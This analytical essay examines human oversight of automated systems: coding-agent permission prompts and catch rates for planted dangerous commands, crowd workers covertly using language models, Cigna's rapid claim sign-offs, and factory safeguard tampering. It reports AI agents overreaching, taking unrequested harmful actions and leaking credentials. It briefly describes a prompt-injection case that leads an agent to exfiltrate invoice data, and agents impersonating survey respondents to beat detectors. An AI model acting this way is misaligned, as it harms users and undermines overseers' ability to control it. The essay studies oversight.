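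Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence for it. A user in Manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas without prompts the same user has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore probably rise even if people watched no more closely than before.

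The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they had intervened because of a risky or destructive command, though 65% said they had done so because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction.

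The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, concluding that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption. The most experienced users are also unusual, because the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and may have been readier to skip prompts from the start.

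An outside dataset shows a similar interruption rate and more supervision after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The sessions covered eight widely used agents, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7% of turns by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. These developers were clearly paying attention to the results, but it is less clear that they would have noticed an unsafe command along the way, since a session that produces working code can also expose a password.

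### Is using a supplied mode circumvention?

Developers are permitted to use bypass mode and save allow rules, so whether doing so is circumvention depends on how it affects the supervision the prompts were meant to secure. Anthropic argued in February that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, only being in a position to intervene when it matters. But in August it described broad allow rules and bypass mode as part of the same pattern as reflexively clicking through prompts.

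Some developers supervise the agent before or after it runs instead of approving each action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About half (52.3%) said they check the result when the agent has finished, and 50.5% said they set limits before it starts. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of that 40.2% probably review the work later. Other developers don't seem to replace the prompts with any other check. One interviewee described crossing their fingers and hoping that the agent does the right thing.

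Users can also supervise Claude Code earlier, by reviewing a plan before it edits anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently engage more with plans, but a plan doesn't list every command the agent will later run.

Reviewing the work afterwards is a good substitute when the user can see the damage and undo it, as with a bad edit to a file under version control, but it can't undo the leak of a password. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project, where a review of the project's code could easily miss it. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary use, because people are more likely to report serious damage.

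Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other safeguards. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it had no significant association with extra safeguards in any of 110. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The data are self-reported, and a survey of 203 people could miss a modest effect, but the results give little support to the idea that developers who skip prompts usually supervise the same actions later.

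A disposable machine, the kind of setting Anthropic intends for bypass mode, is a different kind of substitute for the prompts because it limits harm without anyone watching. If the machine holds nothing of value and can't reach anything that does, the prompts protect little, and it would be odd to call switching them off circumvention. That changes if the developer copies in real customer data or a working password. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents leaking credentials that users had shared with the sandbox.

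On this view, bypass mode counts as circumvention when the agent can do harm that the user wouldn't catch in time and couldn't undo. The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode is therefore not a circumvention rate, because it may include many sessions on disposable machines and leaves out those that switched to bypass mode partway through. Calculating that rate would require knowing where all these sessions ran and what the agent could reach, which Anthropic's figures don't cover.

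## How many dangerous actions do people stop when a prompt does reach them?

Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% by August. It accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the August figure that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it, because it is almost useless for estimating the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a working check stops.

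Approval rates are a poor measure of how many dangerous commands people stop. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. A perfect reviewer who rejects only that prompt approves 99.9%, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Real users also reject harmless commands, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the task. If they reject 3% of harmless prompts, their approval rate is 96.9% when they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% when they catch none. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% between March and August is just as hard to interpret, since a better model that proposes fewer unwanted commands would produce the same fall.

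Users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for prompts to approve a single command. A plan gives them more to object to, so the gap doesn't show how much less carefully they read prompts.

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous. The simplest way is to plant them.

### The planted-command experiment

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

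The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The 5% is not far above the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject in ordinary use, so by that stage the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, which we would need to know to check this.

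Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing depended on how a session unfolded, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Some of the decline would then come from differences between testers rather than a loss of attention.

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

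| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person would have raised that by about half a percentage point.

The gain is small partly because people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of 6. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a combined rate of 9.5%, but the actual rate was 10.4%, so this method slightly overestimates the strength of the two checks here.

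This calculation applies to a person who sees every prompt. Someone who saw only the few commands a reviewer was unsure about might pay more attention to each.

Some of the 910 approvals may have come from testers who read the command and failed to recognise the danger, rather than from rubber-stamping. In Reason's terms, that would be a mistake and not a violation. It is unclear how many testers could have recognised the danger, because Anthropic's article calls the participants "professional testers" while its chart caption calls them "paid developers". The automated reviewer also let 11% of the commands through, so perhaps some were less obviously dangerous than the description suggests.

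The testers had no project of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish a paid job, which probably lowered the catch rate. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, and it is hard to judge which effect was larger. The company that ran the experiment also sells the product.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

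This comparison doesn't give a catch rate, because it leaves out the dangerous commands that people stopped. It also covers only flagged sessions, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who chose auto mode. Some actions in manual sessions could also have run under an allow rule, so that nobody saw a prompt for them.

### Two studies in which people stopped more

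Human reviewers look much better in a study from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

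One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required. Their overall approval rate works out to about 73%, far below the 97% for Claude Code. Much of that difference is because a larger share of the requests they saw deserved refusal.

A second group of 44 had help from Yan's automated reviewer and blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. The reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, so people decided whether to block them in both groups, and comparing the groups doesn't show whether people did as well as the reviewer. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 required actions.

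The remaining 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. After adjustment, that rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to approve each action, and the gap remained when Yan excluded people recruited later to fill up the rules group. Few of the overreaching actions went ahead because a rule allowed them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

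An action can count as overreach without being dangerous. In the group that judged every action, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises from 59.6% to about 68%. The lowest approval rate was 21%, for a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Approval of the remaining five actions ranged from 32% to 35%.

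Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested more clearly unsafe requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt, which differed in how much they showed.

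| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests among those shown | Share of bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, only actions the reviewer passed on | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details of the action | 6 of 12 | 56.7% |
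| Hossain and colleagues, details, user's restriction and full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, same facts arranged to show the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

This difference affects whether a person is worth keeping in the loop. If people had stopped 60% of the commands that got past Anthropic's automated reviewer, the overall catch rate would have risen from 89% to nearly 96%, instead of to 89.6%.

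### Rare and unexpected dangers

The studies differ most obviously in how often something bad came up. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

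The students knew the proportion before each block of images, so they weren't caught by surprise. When nearly everything is harmless, "harmless" is usually the right answer, and people seem to need stronger evidence before they give any other. Dangerous commands presumably make up far fewer than one in ten prompts. But blood cells are hard to tell apart by eye, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise for someone who reads it. The prevalence effect probably lowers catch rates for prompts too, but we can't infer by how much from the blood cell task.

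Rarity also can't be the whole explanation, because people can miss common problems if they don't expect them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks to complete with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking. When the only protection was a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of people reported afterwards that they had noticed something unusual. When alerts interrupted the work if the agent's output looked suspicious, 25.0% did.

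Participants in that study had to notice misleading results, which is harder than judging an explicit request. Still, one said they were too focused on solving the problem to notice any risk alerts, and a developer in the middle of a coding task could easily treat a permission prompt the same way. Participants with advanced technical expertise did no better than the others. Under the general disclaimer, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest, though the gap is small.

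Yan's participants had much more reason to be on guard, because before the simulated day began they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described unrequested actions: buying an optional extra, posting a public update, permanently deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages. Six of the seven overreaching actions match one of those descriptions. The seventh was the call to the airport, which 88% approved. That action was also among the least harmful, so the lack of a matching question may not be why so many approved it, but the questionnaire could well have raised the catch rate for the other six.

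Yan's results also suggest that making bad requests more common stops helping people catch them beyond some point. The group with the automated reviewer saw ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. They had also learned at the start that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt was a mild warning. They still caught no more than the group that saw seven bad requests among 18.

### What the prompt shows

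Yan's prompts were in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and kept the technical names behind an information button. A coding agent's prompt often shows a shell command. Some users can't interpret the command, and even for those who can, its text may not reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), approvers who relied on a shell command's text blocked dangerous commands and harmless ones that looked the same. When they could see what the command had done in a trial run, they let through less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands.

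Hossain and colleagues tested how the contents of a prompt affect what people approve. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description and 24.2% when it spelled out the consequence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the simplest version to 85.8% with the fullest.

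Better prompts took longer to judge. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the consequence version. At those rates, reviewing 100 prompts in a session would take about 27 minutes or 55 minutes. Few developers would put up with either, so the benefit might shrink in ordinary use as people hurried.

Poor wording is a weaker explanation for the planted-command result than for the results of Hossain and colleagues' study. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in that study looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier, and the short prompt didn't repeat the restriction that the request would break. People who saw that version often had no way to tell that a request was unsafe. The command in Anthropic's experiment was supposed to look dangerous without any context. Unless many of the testers couldn't read shell commands,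 a clearer prompt would have helped only those who were still reading the prompts.

### Repetition

People respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which is called habituation. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before coding agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite work from 2010 in which people accepted consent dialogs without thinking them through when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study which found that people habituate less to warnings when their appearance varies.

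Habituation differs from tiredness, which makes a reviewer worse at judging everything. A habituated reviewer has learned that a particular kind of prompt can be dismissed, but may still look closely at an unfamiliar one. The planted command appeared in a prompt that looked like all the others, so habituation should have its strongest effect there. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing the prompt's appearance after 50 approvals and checking whether the catch rate recovers.

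In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and said it was impossible to go through them all.

Repetition within a session can explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but not why the catch rate was only 17% near the start. Yan's participants answered up to 18 prompts and caught more than three times as many. Anthropic's testers may already have been habituated if they used coding agents in their own work.

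Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention either. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action. This may be partly because anyone who had forbidden a category outright never saw a prompt for it, which left those decisions to people more open to such actions. Some may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this.

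### Do people look harder when more is at stake?

Participants risked nothing of their own in any of these experiments, so stakes can't explain why the results differed. But people might be more careful at work, where the stakes are real, than they were in any of the studies. Anthropic seems to assume this, because it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

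Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI said they checked its work more closely when a task was important and less closely when they were short of time or the AI had done well before. If people treat prompts the same way, they could catch few dangerous commands in a throwaway test environment but a larger share of those that touch a live database.

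Other results make this harder to believe. Li and colleagues' participants rated a medical task the most serious of the nine scenarios (4.33 out of 5), but only 7.3% noticed the attack in it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

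Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make anyone careless. Perhaps the developers who rely most on agents follow the news about them and also have the most prompts to get through.

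Developers who review code carefully may not take the same care with approval prompts. In the survey, 61% of careful code reviewers still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to do this for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

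Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Their figures therefore describe habits rather than failures, and can't be used to calculate what share of dangerous actions people stop.

People may also overstate how carefully they read prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Those who say they read carefully may be describing what they intend to do. In Yan's study, people sometimes approved actions they had said the assistant should never take. Among those who wrote rules, there were 56 cases in which someone had ruled out an action beforehand but later got a prompt for it because they had set the broader category to "ask". They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

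People can also sincerely check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but when the defective code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that couldn't have exposed it, and others had seen evidence of it and misread it. A developer who reads every prompt carefully could therefore still catch few dangerous actions.

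## Do people paid to judge AI output hand the judging to a machine?

Drivers and developers supervise systems they use for their own purposes, but organisations also pay people to judge the output of systems those people don't use. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to pick the better of two answers, then train the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. Researchers pay people to label test examples, and score a model by how often its answers match the labels. Health insurers employ doctors to sign off refusals that software has proposed.

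The doctor's signature is an approval check in the strict sense, because the refusal isn't issued until the doctor signs. Ratings and labels are checks in a looser sense. The model doesn't stop for each one, but its developers rely on them to decide what it learns and whether it is good enough to release. In each case the organisation receives a choice, a label or a signature as a proxy for the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer can supply it without judging anything, by pasting the task into a language model or signing a whole batch at once.

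When a paid reviewer submits a model's judgement without saying so, the organisation loses an independent opinion. Suppose a developer has one model grade another's answers and pays people to catch the grader's mistakes. If those people consult the same grader, its mistakes get through both checks, and the developer believes a person has checked the grades. Comparing the reviewers with each other might not expose this, because two people who ask the same model will tend to agree. The model's judgement may still be good, as when Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. But *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) points out that an organisation that wants a model's judgement can ask the model directly and probably pay less.

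### Summaries written by ChatGPT in 2023

In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues measured how often workers handed their tasks to a machine on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, and ended up with 46 distinct summaries.

They trained a classifier to find the machine-written summaries, using summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019 and 320 that they generated with ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate on examples held back from training. A general-purpose commercial detector recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

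The estimate that 33–46% of the summaries involved a language model comes from two probability cutoffs. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) more than 50% likely to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) more than 98% likely. With so few summaries, sampling error widens the range to 20–61%.

The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the classifier never saw. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as machine-written. The logs support the classifier, although five typed summaries are a small sample for checking false alarms. The researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model, so their estimate of machine use was probably higher than the rate for crowd work in general at the time.

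In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage the practice on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research. They divided 720 workers among nine versions of the same task. Some versions asked for a summary in the worker's own words (an indirect request), and others told workers outright not to use a language model. Some also made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of summaries written with a model.

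| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the estimate by just over 40%. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The measures had side effects. Disabling copy and paste removed one of the researchers' best signs of model use. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those from workers told not to use a model kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Machine-written summaries kept more of these keywords than human ones (40% against 31%), so a client who paid for quality measured this way would have rewarded workers for using a model.

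Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was not much help. Of the 31 who were caught because they pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface or finished implausibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

More recent measurements come mostly from surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 Americans on Prolific and MTurk to answer questions about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using a model. On the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

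All of these people had approval ratings above 98%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all their work, so a good record on the platform evidently didn't screen out model use. The MTurk figure may reflect organised fraud as much as individual shortcuts, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses and nobody on Prolific did.

The two sets of studies used different tasks and detection methods, so the rise from 46% to 84% on MTurk and the fall from about 30% to 8% on Prolific don't establish a trend. Other estimates that Xu and Malkin collect range from 21% of focus-group participants to 45% of survey participants, but the 45% includes everyone who copied or pasted anything.

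Using a model isn't always circumvention either, since someone can do the judging themselves and have a model correct their grammar. Xu and Malkin couldn't distinguish people who did this from those who pasted in the question and submitted the model's answer.

The researchers tried to prevent AI use, with inconclusive results on Prolific and discouraging ones on MTurk. On Prolific, none of the 50 participants they asked to avoid AI was flagged, compared with four of the 50 who got no such request. On MTurk, they disabled copy and paste for 51 participants. About 29% then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some answers still read like a chatbot's, including 72 words on why Ada Lovelace would make a good dinner guest. Keystroke records were missing for 14%, which suggests that some participants had tampered with the page's monitoring code.

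Older quality controls also worked poorly in the survey. Clients often discard the fastest responses, but flagged participants took a median of about 10 minutes against 6 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Language models can pass the usual attention questions, which ask respondents to tick a particular box. On a reading-comprehension question, 67% of the flagged group answered correctly against 91% of the rest, perhaps because flagged participants used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and nearly all the unflagged ones came from Prolific, so the gap may have more to do with the platform than with model use.

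Detection has become harder as models have improved. The 2023 classifier worked because ChatGPT's summaries resembled one another, and the 2025 flags worked because people pasted their answers. An agent that fills in the form itself need not paste anything or write answers that resemble one another. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such agents, which were not yet widely available. When they tried some, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer.

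An agent told to impersonate a respondent is a more serious problem. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and mixed them with human ones. Existing text detectors readily caught simple uses of a model, but did little better than chance when an agent took on the persona of a whole respondent. The agents still left traces in how they behaved across a survey, and combining several of these clues worked better than any existing detector. However, targeted instructions to the agent could remove individual clues. Because the researchers produced the AI answers themselves, the study shows what a determined cheat could do but doesn't measure how many people do it.

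There seem to be no comparable figures for people who rate model answers or label data. Those jobs often end in a click, which leaves no text for a classifier to examine and no pasting to log. A worker can show a model both answers and click on the one it picks.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented case of bulk sign-off involves a much simpler technology. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how one of the largest US health insurers refused payment for routine tests and treatments. It drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

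Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former executives, a conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests than to review them. That changed with PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system in which software picked out claims that didn't match Cigna's list of which diagnoses justified which procedures. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

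Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000. Giving each of those claims one minute would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months.

The speed doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. If the list was sound, a doctor who studied each file might have agreed with it nearly every time. But a review is meant to catch the exceptions, and few of those would have been discovered through appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Across insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials issued in 2021, according to federal data reported by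 PBS News Hour.

One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned it. The test had found a deficiency. His case shows that a patient's file can contain a good reason to pay, and that a second review by the insurer's own staff may not correct a wrong refusal.

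Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings and that patients had already received the care in question, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Responding to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to help determine whether services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

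Patients had brought that lawsuit in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so when they used PxDx. The judge rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

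At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what Cigna's doctors actually did. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, and found that three of the six patients had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Those documents may eventually show how long the reviews took. The two sides proposed a timetable for deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, with motions due as late as May 2027.

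### Defeating a check through workload

An employer sets reviewers' hours and caseloads, so it can give them less time per case than a judgement takes without telling anybody to skip the review. If ProPublica's account is right, this happened at Cigna. Muney said that reviewing every refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Its former doctors said the claims lacked even basic information about the patient, so a director who wanted to slow down would have had little to examine.

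An employer can itself circumvent the check by setting a workload that it knows is too heavy for reviewers to supervise. A doctor who signs off at that pace is rubber-stamping, but this is close to what Reason calls a situational violation, because the job leaves no workable way to follow the rule. The employer's part is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call managers' "abuse" of automation.

An auditor who checked only for signatures would find none missing or forged. The auditor could find the problem by checking how many claims each doctor signed and how long the doctor spent on them. Cigna recorded the number of claims in its own spreadsheets. An excessive workload is therefore easier to detect than a crowd worker's hidden use of a model, provided that someone outside the company can see the records.

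### How paid reviewers differ from drivers and developers

A medical director can sign a decision without reviewing it, just as a driver can nudge the steering wheel without watching the road or a developer can approve a permission prompt without reading it. The driver may crash and the developer may lose their own files, but when a paid reviewer approves a bad decision, the loss usually falls on a patient or on whoever later relies on the data. Crowd workers are also typically paid by the task, so they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. ProPublica reports that Cigna tracked its doctors' output, but not that it paid them per claim.

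Paid review is easier to check than driving because the organisation can slip in cases whose right answer it already knows. An insurer could add some refusals that a careful doctor would reverse, and anyone signing in bulk would miss them. This works less well against crowd workers who use a language model, because the model may get the planted cases right.

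## Why do people defeat checks?

Crowd workers save time by pasting their tasks into a language model, and developers save time by turning off an agent's prompts. Safety researchers have studied this kind of shortcut longest in factories, where guards and sensors keep workers away from moving machinery. Some workers remove these devices, or bridge them so that the machine runs as if they were in place. The devices don't check anyone's attention, but the worker faces much the same choice as the driver or the developer, between putting up with the safeguard and finishing the job sooner.

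### Tampering with factory machines

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined two German surveys. It was a report for the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. In one survey, about 1,000 safety experts estimated how common tampering was. DGUV, the HVBG's successor, gives their estimate as at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, counting both permanent and temporary tampering. In the other survey, inspectors recorded the details of about 200 cases and the operators' reasons.

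That figure is an average of expert estimates, not a count. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who worked on the project, also describe it in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006) as a share of protective devices (14% permanently defeated and 23% temporarily), which may differ from the share of machines. The experts were judging metalworking firms, so the estimate may not hold for other industries.

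DGUV's newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers more industries. It reports the answers of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, collected between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The overall estimate is lower than the earlier 37%, but this may only reflect the wider range of industries, since the estimate for wood and metal firms alone was 39.6%. However, 57.3% of respondents thought tampering had declined over the past decade.

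Both surveys suggest that workers tamper with devices that get in their way. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. In these tasks a worker often needs to watch the machine move, which a closed guard can prevent. Lüken and colleagues found that on some machines workers could not use certain special operating modes without tampering. Reason calls this kind of tampering a situational violation.

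Workers seem to defeat safety devices less often when the devices obstruct them less. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when something breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers hindering workers less. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, and the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

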